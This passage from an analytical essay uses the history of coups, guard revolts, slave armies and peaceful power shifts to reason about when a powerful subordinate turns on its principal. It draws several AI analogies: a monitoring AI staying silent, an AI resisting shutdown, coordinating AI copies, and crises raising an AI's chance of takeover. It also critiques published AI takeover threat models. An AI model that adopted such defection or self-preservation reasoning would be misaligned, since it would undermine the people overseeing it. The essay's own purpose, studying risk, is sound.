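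McMahon and Slantchev's model also implies that a ruler does better to hire the ablest general and give him fewer resources, because competence costs her nothing and resources are expensive. This contradicts the common belief that dictators protect themselves by promoting loyal fools, which Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin had supported by arguing that a less competent minister is less likely to notice when betrayal would benefit him. McMahon and Slantchev tracked the 27 men besides Saddam who served in Iraq's high command in 1987 and 1988. After the war with Iran ended, 19 kept their posts or were promoted, two died, two retired and four disappeared from the record. A ruler who preferred incompetent officers would have removed successful commanders once the danger passed. But this is only one regime, and Saddam had drawn many of his officers from his own party and region, so they had probably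 already passed a test of loyalty.

### Armies that bargain and armies that stand aside

The general in this model can't ask for anything, and he always fights if he is loyal. In Svolik's (2013) *Contracting on Violence*, the army can make demands. Only soldiers can defeat large, organised and possibly violent opposition, so dictators who face it need the army. The army uses this leverage to demand more independence and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the government breaks the resulting bargain.

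Svolik's model implies that an army is most likely to intervene when the threat from the population is intermediate. A ruler who faces little opposition can manage without the army and has no reason to give it much influence. A ruler who faces overwhelming opposition has to concede so much to the army that it gets what it wants without intervening. When the threat is intermediate, the ruler needs the army but is tempted to give it less than it could demand, and each side may misjudge how far it can push the other.

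Svolik tested this prediction on an original dataset of military interventions in many countries, and reports that the data support it. The prediction is hard to test because nobody can observe the threat of mass opposition directly, and the armies and police that governments maintain affect how much opposition anyone sees. McMahon and Slantchev also question his explanation, in which the army may intervene because it can't see everything the government does and believes the government has cheated. They point out that military budgets and laws are usually visible, and that officers help write them.

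In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) considers an army that can either attempt a coup or let a popular uprising or a rebellion bring the ruler down. In Egypt in 2011, for example, the army declined to fire on the crowds demanding President Mubarak's departure. Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old one.

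The option to stand aside can reverse the effect of a strong enemy. In the example above, the general facing an enemy of strength 4 gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.1 from a coup. If he expects a position worth 0.2 under the rebels, he does better to stand aside. If the rebels would shoot him, standing aside is worth nothing, so he fights them. Paine therefore expects a competent army to be loyal only when the enemy is a radical movement that threatens the regime's whole elite, and expects rulers to put competence first only then. An AI used to watch other AIs could similarly defect by not reporting what it saw.

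| Account | What the army can do | When the ruler is in most danger from it |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon and Slantchev | Obey or attempt a coup | When she overestimates the enemy and makes the army too strong |
| Svolik | Bargain, and intervene if the ruler breaks the deal | When mass opposition is neither weak nor overwhelming |
| Paine | Obey, attempt a coup or let the ruler fall | When the army is competent and could live with the ruler's opponents |

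Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the officers' future. McMahon and Slantchev's model and Svolik's model both predict few coups when a threat is severe, but in the first the officers fear the enemy, and in the second the ruler has already given them what they want. In Paine's model, officers may be neither frightened nor satisfied, but can still avoid a coup because they expect to keep their jobs. Judged only by the number of coups, all three armies would appear loyal, although Paine's would abandon its ruler.

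### Officers join the side they expect to win

A few officers start a coup and thousands of others have to decide how to respond, but all three accounts treat the army as one person. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that plotters have to prepare in secret, trust one another not to back out, and win over or neutralise the units they haven't told. They suggest that the difficulty of coordinating all this might explain why the huge armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea stayed out of power, but think few countries have armies large enough for it to matter much.

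Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews about coups in Ghana, treats a coup as a coordination game. Most officers want above all to avoid a civil war within the army and to avoid ending up on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. Some scholars instead treat a coup as a battle, won by the side with more force, or as an election, won by the side that more officers prefer.

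Suppose an officer values backing the winner at 0.8 if the ruler wins and 0.6 if the coup does, and backing the loser at zero. He prefers the ruler, but he joins the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above 57 per cent, because 0.57 times 0.6 is about the same as 0.43 times 0.8. If every officer reasons this way, an army that likes its ruler can still abandon him in an afternoon, and one that dislikes him can obey for decades because each officer expects the rest to obey.

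Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. They seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". In two coups, a comparison of forces would have predicted the wrong result. On the last day of 1981, Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer, began his overthrow of Ghana's elected government with only a small band of soldiers. The plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry. But they left Boris Yeltsin free to denounce them from the top of a tank, commanders began to doubt that the coup would succeed, and it collapsed within three days.

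Singh also found that coups led by the most senior commanders succeeded most often, followed by those led by middle-ranking officers and then those from the lower ranks. High rank helps an officer shape what others expect. A general can call a meeting to tell his colleagues that a coup is about to happen, while a sergeant has to capture a broadcasting station to reach them.

The chapter *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) opens with an eighteenth-century passage from David Hume, who wrote that a despot might drive his harmless subjects like beasts but had to lead his armed guards "like men, by their opinion". In the flip argument, a group's chance of success (p) can therefore jump without any of its members becoming stronger. It can also stay low while they all grow stronger, unless they can coordinate, and copies of one AI might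 find that easier than officers do.

### How often coups happen and succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) is the most widely used list of coups. (This is Jonathan Powell, not Robert Powell, who wrote on war as a commitment problem.) The list includes illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, 227 succeeded, just under half.

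*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses a later version of the data, reports 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024. If the earlier entries did not change, successful coups fell from nearly four a year before 2011 to fewer than 1.5 a year afterwards. Powell and Thyne still update the list. They added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, but had not yet coded its outcome and said that substantial revisions would follow.

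A second dataset, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, uses a broader definition and covers 1945 to early 2026. It records 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54 per cent. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. If these count as failures, the success rate drops to 41 per cent. There must also have been plots that nobody discovered, which the dataset cannot include.

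The success rate among recorded attempts is probably higher than an ordinary army's chance of taking power, because officers usually act only when they think they can win. Even so, about half of these attempts failed. Attempts are also rare. If the world had an average of about 140 independent states between 1950 and 2010, there was roughly one attempt per country every 19 years on average.

Africa and the Americas together accounted for 68 per cent of coup attempts up to 2010, and Europe for less than 3 per cent. European armies were among the best equipped in the world throughout the period, so military strength can't explain the difference. Wealth, elections and long-established civilian rule probably explain much of it, but many countries with few coups had all three, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

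### Rival forces, purges and pay

A ruler who fears the army can set up other armed units to oppose it, such as a presidential guard or a militia under separate command. Erica De Bruin studied this practice, called counterbalancing, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on the security forces of 110 countries. She found that coups were less likely to succeed where such units existed, because soldiers outside the army's chain of command were more willing to resist. But the units did not reliably deter officers from attempting coups, and resistance raised the risk that a failed coup would turn into a civil war.

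De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new unit. The army can see that it is about to lose strength and influence, so it has the same reason to act early as a declining state facing a stronger rival. The officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 resented the growth of his presidential guard.

An earlier study by Jonathan Powell was more favourable to parallel forces. According to McMahon and Slantchev, it found that these and similar precautions reduced both the risk of a coup attempt and its chance of success. The two results may be compatible if a long-standing unit deters some plotters while a new one alarms them. Rulers who expect a coup are also the most likely to create such units, so it is hard to separate the effect of a unit from the effect of the danger that led to it.

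Purges carry a similar risk. An officer who learns he is about to lose his post or his life has little left to gain from obedience. The same is true of an AI that learns its operators are about to switch it off. Milton Obote of Uganda came to fear his general Idi Amin and reduced Amin's authority. Amin overthrew him in January 1971.

Jun Koga Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) that dictators understand this danger. She found that they tend to purge when their rivals are least able to strike back, rather than when a coup is most likely. This is especially so soon after they take power in a coup of their own, before other officers have had time to organise. A purge at that point can lower the risk of later coups. Many purges pass without a coup, but this is poor evidence that purging is safe, because dictators avoid it when it would be most dangerous.

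Philip Roessler argues that in sub-Saharan Africa, a ruler who removes whole ethnic groups from the army lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of a civil war, because the excluded leaders can no longer strike from inside the government. McMahon and Slantchev add that the excluded group then becomes a common enemy, which keeps the remaining officers loyal.

Higher pay seems less likely to provoke a coup. Powell found that armies with more funding per soldier attempted fewer coups, and that the coups they did attempt were no more likely to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev object that military budgets combine salaries and pensions, which make obedience more attractive, with weapons and training, which make a coup easier. Their model treats these separately, with opposite effects on loyalty. Powell's result therefore can't show which kind of spending kept the armies loyal, though it counts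 against the idea that any increase in a military budget is dangerous.

Soldiers must also believe that their pay will continue. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that an army which has repressed the population for a dictator has reason to prevent a transition to democracy. A democratic government would need the army less and could not credibly promise to keep its pay as high. McMahon and Slantchev answer that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup should keep wages high. That holds as long as the army remains dangerous, but a patient government could shrink it a little each year.

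Rulers who can't afford good salaries sometimes let their security services enrich themselves instead. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models a ruler whose agents can increase their income by demanding political influence, which reduces what the ruler gets from power, or through corruption, which doesn't. In the model, corruption distorts the agents' incentives to prevent threats to the regime, so the ruler is more likely to survive, and the agents are better off, if the agents can only demand influence.

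## Guards, slave soldiers and colonial troops who turned

The coup statistics begin in 1945, too late to show how a single force behaves over centuries. The Roman emperors' bodyguard lasted more than three hundred years, and the Ottoman sultans' infantry more than four hundred. Historians can ask whether these forces had grown stronger before they turned on their rulers, what grievance they had, how they coordinated and what they did with power. If the flip argument applies to them, most of their revolts should have followed a rise in strength.

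### The Praetorian Guard

Augustus set up the Praetorian Guard around 27 BC to protect the emperor. It had between 4,500 and 9,000 men, while well over 100,000 legionaries served on the frontiers. The Guard could never have beaten the whole army, but it was the largest force near the emperor. In AD 23 its commander, Sejanus, moved its scattered units into one camp on the edge of Rome, which made it much easier for the men to act together.

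Eighteen years later, officers of the Guard killed the emperor Caligula. Their leader, Cassius Chaerea, resented Caligula for mocking his high voice and giving him obscene passwords to pass on. Some of the plotters hoped to restore the Republic, but the ordinary guardsmen didn't want this because a republic would have no emperor to guard. They found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding in the palace, took him to their camp and made him emperor. Claudius gave each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay, and executed Chaerea.

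The revolt of 193 ended much worse for the Guard. The emperor Commodus, who had let the guardsmen do much as they liked, died in a palace plot on the last night of 192. His successor, Pertinax, tried to restore discipline and struggled to find the money he had promised them. After he had ruled for 87 days, two or three hundred guardsmen marched to the palace and killed him. No other troops in Rome would fight for Pertinax, though the Guard was no stronger than it had been a year earlier.

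The guardsmen had no candidate, so they auctioned the throne from their camp. Didius Julianus won it by bidding 25,000 sesterces a man and reigned for 66 days. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, then marched on Rome, ordered the guardsmen to parade without their weapons, surrounded them and dismissed them all. The guardsmen could kill an emperor almost at will, but they couldn't defend the one they chose against a frontier army. An AI that could escape its operators but couldn't protect itself afterwards would be in a similar position.

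### The Mamluks in Egypt

Mamluks were slave soldiers. Traders sold boys, many of them Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, to Muslim rulers, who converted them to Islam and trained them as elite cavalry. Ahmed (2021), in *Muslim conquest and institutional formation*, explains why rulers expected them to be loyal. They came from abroad, so they had few ties to local elites who might want to overthrow the ruler. They lived on land taxes that the ruler gave them the right to collect. They couldn't leave this right to their sons, so they had an interest in keeping him in power.

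*How Enslaved Warriors Built an Empire and Defeated Mighty Invaders* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the mamluks before 1250 as loyal enforcers. Many were, but some turned on their rulers. In 861 Turkish slave soldiers killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Iraq, and by 870 they had helped overthrow three of his successors.

In Egypt, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a regiment of perhaps 1,000 mamluks in the 1240s and relied on it more than on his free troops. He died in November 1249, while a French crusade under Louis IX was invading. His mamluks stopped the French at Mansura in February 1250, and Louis surrendered in April. Less than four weeks later, the mamluks killed al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah.

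The mamluks had become stronger, but they had already been strong enough to kill al-Salih and had served him until he died. Turanshah had arrived from northern Mesopotamia only in February and was giving the best posts to his own followers. He reportedly got drunk and slashed the tops off candles while calling out the names of his father's officers. The timing also fits the guardianship model, in which an army is most dangerous once its enemy is gone.

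Mamluks who had trained together under one master regarded each other almost as brothers, which helped them trust one another in a plot. They put al-Salih's widow on the throne, replaced her with one of their own officers within three months, and ruled Egypt until 1517. But there were roughly fifty reigns in those 267 years, and many ended in a coup. Each usurper needed mamluks of his own, so he faced the same danger as the dynasty he had replaced.

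### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans created the Janissaries in the late fourteenth century, at first from captives and later mainly from Christian boys whom officials took from their families in the Balkans. The Janissaries rioted over pay and took sides in succession disputes. In 1512 they helped force Bayezid II to hand the throne to his son Selim. But they did not kill a reigning sultan until 1622, about 240 years after their founding.

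The number of Janissaries grew from about 13,000 in 1567 to nearly 38,000 in 1609. The young sultan Osman II blamed them for a failed campaign against Poland in 1621. When he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, they suspected he meant to raise a new army in the provinces to replace them. They rebelled, and Osman was dead within days. They returned his mentally ill uncle Mustafa to the throne. No Janissary tried to become sultan, then or later, since almost everyone in the empire accepted that only a member of the Ottoman family could rule.

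The same belief later protected Mahmud II. During a Janissary revolt in 1808, he had his brother killed, which left him the last adult man in the dynasty, so the rebels had nobody to replace him with. He spent the next 18 years promoting loyal officers, strengthening the artillery and winning over religious leaders. When he announced a new European-style corps in 1826, the Janissaries mutinied. His gunners shelled their barracks, killing thousands and ending the revolt within a day.

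The 1826 payroll listed over 100,000 Janissaries, but many were shopkeepers and craftsmen who seldom trained. Their real strength had fallen far behind the sultan's, and they probably rebelled because they expected it to fall further. They had stopped earlier reforms by revolting, most recently in 1808, and seem to have misjudged how well Mahmud had prepared.

### Francesco Sforza

Francesco Sforza was a mercenary commander who fought both for and against the duke of Milan, Filippo Maria Visconti, and married the duke's daughter. When the duke died in 1447 without a legitimate heir, the Milanese declared a republic and hired Sforza to fight Venice. He won a major victory for them in September 1448, but changed sides a month later because he suspected they were negotiating a peace with Venice that would leave him with nothing.

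Coordination was easy for Sforza because his soldiers had contracts with him, not with the city. He blockaded Milan until its people were starving. In February 1450 a crowd overthrew the government and let him in, and his soldiers handed out bread. He ruled for 16 years, and his family held the duchy, with interruptions, until 1535.

The republic was much weaker than the duke had been. It was new and divided, and its best army belonged to Sforza. Unlike a palace guard, Sforza had other cities that would gladly hire him if the Milanese stopped paying. That raised the value of failure, F, because a defeated mercenary could often find another employer.

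### The Bengal Army

In 1857 the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, had about 232,000 Indian soldiers, or sepoys, and 45,000 British ones, a ratio of roughly five to one. Sepoys had far outnumbered British troops for decades, and the ratio had risen slightly because Britain had withdrawn some regiments for the Crimean War.

Many sepoys in the Company's Bengal Army were high-caste Hindus from Awadh, a kingdom the Company annexed in 1856. They had lost allowances for service outside the old frontiers, and the Company now required new recruits to serve overseas, which many feared would make them lose their caste. In early 1857 a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat.

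At Meerut, 85 cavalrymen refused the cartridges. Their commander had them shackled in front of the garrison on 9 May, and the next day their comrades rose and freed them. Meerut had one of the largest British contingents in India, with more than 2,000 British soldiers to about 2,400 sepoys. The sepoys would have faced weaker opposition almost anywhere else, so relative strength does not explain why the revolt started there.

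The mutineers rode to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, as their leader, which gave other regiments a cause to join. These regiments rose over several months, many of them when they thought the British were about to disarm them. All but 12 of the Bengal Army's 74 regular infantry regiments mutinied or were disbanded. The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay stayed almost entirely loyal, although sepoys greatly outnumbered British troops there too. Their sepoys came from other regions and castes and had lost less, so grievances explain which armies mutinied better than the ratio of sepoys to British troops does. The British retook Delhi in September and had crushed most of the revolt by the end of 1858.

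Britain responded by making it harder for the sepoys to coordinate another rebellion or win one. By 1863 there were between 125,000 and 135,000 Indian soldiers in India and about 62,000 British ones, a ratio of about two to one. British troops took over nearly all the artillery, and recruiters mixed men from different communities. The Indian Army never again rebelled on a comparable scale, but the government also became more careful about religion and caste, so the new ratio may not be the only reason.

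### Saint-Domingue

In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, force alone kept most enslaved people at work. They were not soldiers, but they outnumbered white residents by about 12 to one in 1754 and about 15 to one by 1789. Despite their numbers and the strength of their grievance, they did not stage a general revolt until August 1791.

By then the French Revolution had divided their masters. Rich planters wanted more freedom from Paris, poorer whites resented the planters, and royal officials distrusted both. In May 1791 the National Assembly gave political rights to some free people of colour, and white colonists threatened to defy it. Enslaved drivers and coachmen, who could travel between plantations, planned the revolt at secret meetings. Within weeks of its start, tens of thousands had joined and were burning the sugar estates of the northern plain.

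At first the rebels asked for less than victory might have brought. In December 1791 their leaders offered to help end the revolt in return for milder conditions and freedom for a few hundred leaders and officers, a number they later cut to about sixty. The colonial assembly refused. In 1793, with Britain and Spain attacking the colony, the French commissioners were desperate for soldiers and abolished slavery. Haiti became independent in 1804. Jamaica had about ten enslaved people to every white resident and several large revolts, but none overthrew its rulers, who were more united and had a strong garrison.

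### Whether their strength had risen

| Revolt | Growth in the subordinate's own strength | Change on the principal's side |
|---|---|---|
| Praetorian Guard, 41 | Gathered in one camp 18 years earlier | Caligula had made enemies among officers and senators |
| Praetorian Guard, 193 | None obvious | A new emperor with no loyal troops in Rome |
| Mamluks, 1250 | Larger and more important over a decade | An unfamiliar heir and a defeated invader |
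| Janissaries, 1622 | Numbers had nearly tripled | A failed war and talk of a new army |
| Janissaries, 1826 | Had declined | The sultan had prepared for 18 years |
| Sforza, 1450 | Some, from victory in the field | No ducal heir, and a divided republic |
| Bengal Army, 1857 | Slight | Fewer British regiments |
| Saint-Domingue, 1791 | Already dominant in numbers | Masters divided by revolution |

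Only some of these revolts followed a clear increase in the subordinates' own strength, and those often came years later. Saint-Domingue is the best evidence that such an increase isn't necessary. The case is consistent with the inequality because p, the chance of success, also depends on how well the other side can resist, and a quarrel among the masters can suddenly raise p. Similarly, an AI system's capabilities are only part of what determines its chance of success. A war between states, or an emergency that left nobody clearly in charge of an AI company, could raise that chance without any change to the system.

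In most of these cases, the subordinates' prospects if they kept obeying had also worsened. The mamluks expected Turanshah to replace them, the Janissaries twice expected a new army to replace them, and Sforza expected a peace that would make him useless. The value of complying (C) was falling, as it does for an AI model that expects retraining or retirement. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because chroniclers search for grievances after a revolt and rarely record them when no revolt follows.

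### Slave armies and the length of reigns

A large dataset can show better than eight chosen revolts whether particular ways of raising an army made rulers safer. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs reigned in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but European kings later reigned much longer than Muslim sultans.

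Blaydes and Chaney attribute much of the difference to how rulers raised their armies. European kings had too little tax revenue to pay for an army, so they relied on landholders who brought their own men and equipment. These lords could resist a king, so he had to bargain with them, and overthrowing him became less attractive. A sultan with mamluks did not need local notables, so he had less reason to compromise with them.

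The *Online Appendix for “The Feudal Revolution and Europe’s Rise”* examines how the reigns of 1,574 rulers ended. Western European rulers were more likely than Muslim ones to lose power through conquest or overthrow in the eighth century, by 14 percentage points, and in the ninth, by 10. From the tenth century on, they were 14 to 35 points less likely to, depending on the century. Some of these estimates are imprecise. The largest, for the fifteenth century, has a standard error of 16 points.

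The appendix also contains a small model of revolt. The army controls a share γ of the land whatever the ruler does, and a revolt succeeds with probability π. A successful revolt gives the soldiers everything, and a failed one leaves them with nothing. They therefore revolt if

π > γ

A slave army that holds a tenth of the land revolts if its chance of success is above 10 per cent, while a feudal army that holds half the land revolts only if its chance is above 50 per cent. This is the inequality for AI with S at 1, F and k at 0, and C equal to the army's share of the land. In this model, feudal soldiers obey because they have more to lose, even if they are just as strong as the slave soldiers.

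The model is less convincing about why a ruler would let a slave army revolt. Suppose π is 0.4 and γ is 0.1. The ruler could give the soldiers another 0.3 and keep 0.6 for certain. If he gives them nothing and they revolt, he also gets 0.6 on average, because he has a 60% chance of defeating them and keeping everything. If fighting destroyed anything, he would do better to pay them. The model excludes this deal by assuming that he must either share his income equally with every soldier or share nothing.

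The statistical comparison has more serious limits. It counts foreign conquests and mutinies alike as depositions, so it can't show how often slave soldiers removed a ruler. The two regions also differed in many other ways. *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, a post on the blog Broadstreet, points to Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell's work on succession in Europe. A ruler without a clear heir is in danger because his supporters doubt that anyone will reward them after his death. European kingdoms increasingly passed the crown to the eldest son, which could have lengthened reigns whatever kind of army the king had.

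Japan provides a partial check, since it developed institutions that many scholars call feudal without Europe's religion or rules of succession. The appendix reports a break in the length of Japanese rulers' reigns in 1142, around the time those institutions emerged. The break is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level, and the evidence comes from only one country.

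Ahmed's reanalysis implies that Muslim rulers averaged about 14 years in power during the period of Muslim conquest, which he dates from 632 to 1100, while Western European rulers averaged about 17. Outside that period, Muslim rulers averaged about 11 years and Western European rulers about 18. He argues that conquest, and the slave armies that came with it, strengthened rulers at first. But slave soldiers became common only in the ninth century, and he says they had spread across the conquered territories by 1100. The gap was therefore wider after rulers had adopted them nearly everywhere, which fits Blaydes and Chaney's argument better. The Mongols also invaded in that later period, and the estimates don't separate the effect of the invasions from that of slave soldiers.

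Blaydes and Chaney wrote in an earlier conference abstract that sultans' rule became less stable over time, but their published abstract claims only that Christian kings became longer-lived compared with sultans. The gap could have grown entirely because kings became safer. If so, it would be evidence that sharing land and power protects a ruler, but not that slave armies became more dangerous.

Historians have mostly ignored the paper, according to *Feudalism as a contested concept*, another Broadstreet post. Many of them reject the word "feudalism" because scholars have applied it to societies with almost nothing in common. The post defends the concept but questions some of the paper's chronology. Blaydes and Chaney link the growing power of landowners to Charlemagne's need for heavily armed horsemen around 800, but the post dates that style of fighting to the late eleventh or early twelfth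 century, after the difference in reigns had already appeared. This objection makes the proposed cause much less certain, though the finding about reigns can still hold.

### The years when nothing happened

A list of revolts can't show how likely a revolt is. Soldiers who revolted a hundred times would be very dangerous if their armies had served a combined 1,000 years, but remarkably safe if the total were 100,000. Chronicles describe the revolts in detail and pass over most of the quiet years, so a reader who collects examples can't tell the two cases apart.

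Machiavelli made Sforza famous as a mercenary who seized the state that hired him, but no mercenary ever seized Venice. Bartolomeo Colleoni, who is far less well known, commanded the republic's army for about twenty years until he died in 1475, and he left Venice much of his fortune. Venice did suspect an earlier commander, Carmagnola, of treason and executed him in 1432.

The Praetorian Guard is one of the few forces whose disloyalty can be roughly counted. It existed for about 338 years, from 27 BC until Constantine disbanded it in AD 312. In 15 to 20 of those years, or about 4 to 6 per cent, guardsmen or their commanders killed, abandoned or coerced an emperor, or joined a plot against one. The range reflects doubtful cases, mainly in the third century. The Guard is not known to have attacked an emperor between 97 and 192.

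But even at 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such event in a twenty-year reign is 64 per cent, if the years are independent. The revolts actually came in clusters, so some emperors were much safer than this and others in much more danger. Guardsmen killed three of the first eighteen emperors, from Augustus to Pertinax, and they or their commanders helped bring down several others. The Guard is known for treachery, but it obeyed in about 95 per cent of years. Which matters more, the annual rate or the risk over a whole reign, depends on whether the principal could recover from a single revolt.

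The record can also make soldiers look more obedient than they were. Rulers had good reason to hide small mutinies, and some plots left no trace. New Roman emperors regularly paid the Praetorian Guard large bonuses, partly out of fear, so in some of its quiet years the Guard had already extorted what it wanted. An AI would likewise have no defections on record if its operators gave it whatever it wanted.

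### How AI writers use these cases

The economist James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), written with extensive help from AI, is the largest collection of such cases in the AI safety literature. It sorts historical and biological examples under thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. One section gives ten examples of hired forces that turned on their employers, including the Praetorian Guard, the Janissaries and the Mamluks.

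Miller says he aims to show that worries about superintelligence follow patterns that have already caused serious harm. A list of examples can support that claim, because it only has to show that such things happen. But he concludes more strongly that people who build powerful AI are taking on roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed". Supporting that conclusion requires some idea of how often people in those roles came to no harm, and the essay includes no cases of loyal service to compare with the revolts.

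The Mamluks support Miller's argument best, since they removed the dynasty that had bought them and kept power for centuries. But he omits Turanshah's threat to replace them, which makes the takeover look like the simple result of their control over the army and the treasury. The Praetorian Guard shows that a small force close to a ruler can extort money and decide who succeeds him. Severus disbanded the Guard a few weeks after it auctioned the throne, which limits the case as evidence about permanent takeover. Miller doesn't mention this.

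He presents the Janissaries as proof that even extreme efforts to instill loyalty fail, and argues that the safeguards backfired by making the men dependent on the corps. But many of the safeguards had lapsed, so the case is better evidence that safeguards weaken when nobody maintains them. From the late sixteenth century, Janissaries could openly marry, their sons joined the corps, and recruitment of Christian boys gradually died out.

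Miller describes a dispute over pay, discipline, promises or control before the break in eight of his ten examples. Carthage cut its mercenaries' wages, and the Byzantine court arranged the murder of the Catalan Company's leader. The two exceptions are the Mamluks, though they did have a grievance, and IBM's loss of the personal computer market to Microsoft. Miller attributes the Wagner Group's march towards Moscow in June 2023 partly to a conflict over control. Two weeks earlier, the Russian defence ministry had ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts that would have ended the group's independence. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023 during a dispute over how soon the regular army would absorb them. These cases are clearer evidence that threatening a powerful subordinate's position is dangerous than that power alone makes a subordinate turn.

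One of the ten cases hardly involves strength. Napoleon sent several thousand Polish soldiers to Saint-Domingue in 1802 to help restore French control, and some deserted or joined the rebels once they understood that they were fighting people who wanted their freedom. The Poles who changed sides were few and far from home. They turned because they objected to what their principal wanted them to do, although such scruples are usually expected to make defection less likely.

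*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six AI risks with a historical precedent. For sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, Chin chooses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition won 44 per cent of the vote, up from 36 per cent in 1970. Seventeen years of dictatorship followed. In Chin's reading, an established system quickly lost control to a powerful entity with conflicting aims, and the takeover was hard to prevent or reverse. He acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup.

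Chile's 1973 coup resembles the AI scenario in the speed of the takeover and the difficulty of undoing it, but it lacks the rapid growth in ability that defines that scenario. Chile's armed forces could probably have seized power at almost any time in the previous four decades, but had largely stayed out of government since 1932. In June 1973 a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace, and the army's commander, Carlos Prats, put the revolt down. Prats resigned in August after fellow officers turned against him, and Augusto Pinochet succeeded him. In September the army was hardly stronger than in June, but it had lost a commander who opposed a coup, and its leaders had agreed to act with the navy, the air force and the national police.

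Chin adds that an AI takeover would be harder to stop if, like a secret human conspiracy, it gave few signs in advance. Although the details of the Chilean plot were secret, there were public signs of danger. Besides the tank revolt, there had been months of strikes, and in August the lower house of Congress accused the government of breaking the constitution and called on the military ministers to act. Allende knew that a coup was likely but couldn't prevent it, because he had no other force able to stop the army. Chile is therefore most useful as a precedent for cases where a principal sees the danger coming but has already lost the means to respond.

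## Power shifts that passed peacefully, and the AI proposals modelled on them

When Britain began giving way to the United States in 1896, it still had by far the stronger navy, with several dozen modern battleships against only a handful of American ones. But by Angus Maddison's estimates, American output had passed Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than 50 percent larger by the mid-1890s. Over the next ten years Britain settled its main disputes with the Americans, mostly on American terms, and withdrew most of its forces from the western hemisphere.

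### Britain's retreat from the Americas

The retreat began with a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In July 1895 Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain submit the whole dispute to arbitration and declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, refused four months later. In December President Cleveland told Congress that an American commission should draw the border and the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it.

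Early in January 1896 the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boers of the Transvaal on defeating a British-led raid, which reminded ministers in London how little support Britain had in Europe. The cabinet decided that month to negotiate. Britain accepted arbitration, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded it about 90 per cent of the disputed land, but Britain had accepted that the United States had a say in such disputes.

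Britain gave up more in later concessions. An 1850 treaty barred both Britain and the United States from controlling a Central American canal alone. Britain at first wanted a better Alaskan border for Canada in return for changing the treaty, but dropped the demand. In 1901, with much of its army fighting in South Africa, it let the United States build and run a canal by itself. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one English judge settled the Alaskan border. The English judge voted with the Americans, and Canada lost most of what it had claimed. From late 1904 the Royal Navy brought ships home to face Germany, and by 1906 the last British garrisons had left Canada.

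Britain also had to worry about France, Russia and Germany. It could not have defended Canada's long land border against the United States, which also supplied much of Britain's wheat. The bargaining model shows why other enemies can make a declining state more peaceful. In the two-round example, a state whose chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3 chose to fight when war cost each side 0.1. If war would also expose that state to a third power, its cost might rise to 0.25, which is enough for the two sides to settle.

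The political scientist Charles Kupchan uses the case in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) to describe how rivals make a lasting peace. A state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them. The other responds with restraint, and each begins to expect more of the same. Their societies become closely integrated only after that. Finally, politicians and the public start to describe the two countries as natural friends. Kupchan thinks diplomacy starts this process and trade deepens it later.

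Kori Schake puts more weight on similarity, arguing in *Safe Passage* (2017) that the transition was peaceful because Britain and the United States had come to resemble each other. Britain had given more men the vote, and the United States was acquiring an empire. Some sense of kinship was present from the start. In January 1896 Arthur Balfour, a member of the cabinet, said that the idea of war with the United States carried "the unnatural horror of a civil war".

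Kupchan's account better explains why Britain made the first concessions. Britain also allied with Japan (1902) and settled its colonial disputes with France (1904) and Russia (1907), though it didn't regard tsarist Russia as kin. Schake's account may better explain why the peace with the United States lasted, since Britain and Japan were at war by the end of 1941. But similarity can't have been enough, because Britain and the United States already shared a language and much of their law when they fought in 1812.

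### The dominions

Britain also gave up authority over some of its own subordinates. Its settler colonies in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, later known as dominions, took orders from London in the early nineteenth century, but by 1931 they could lawfully refuse them.

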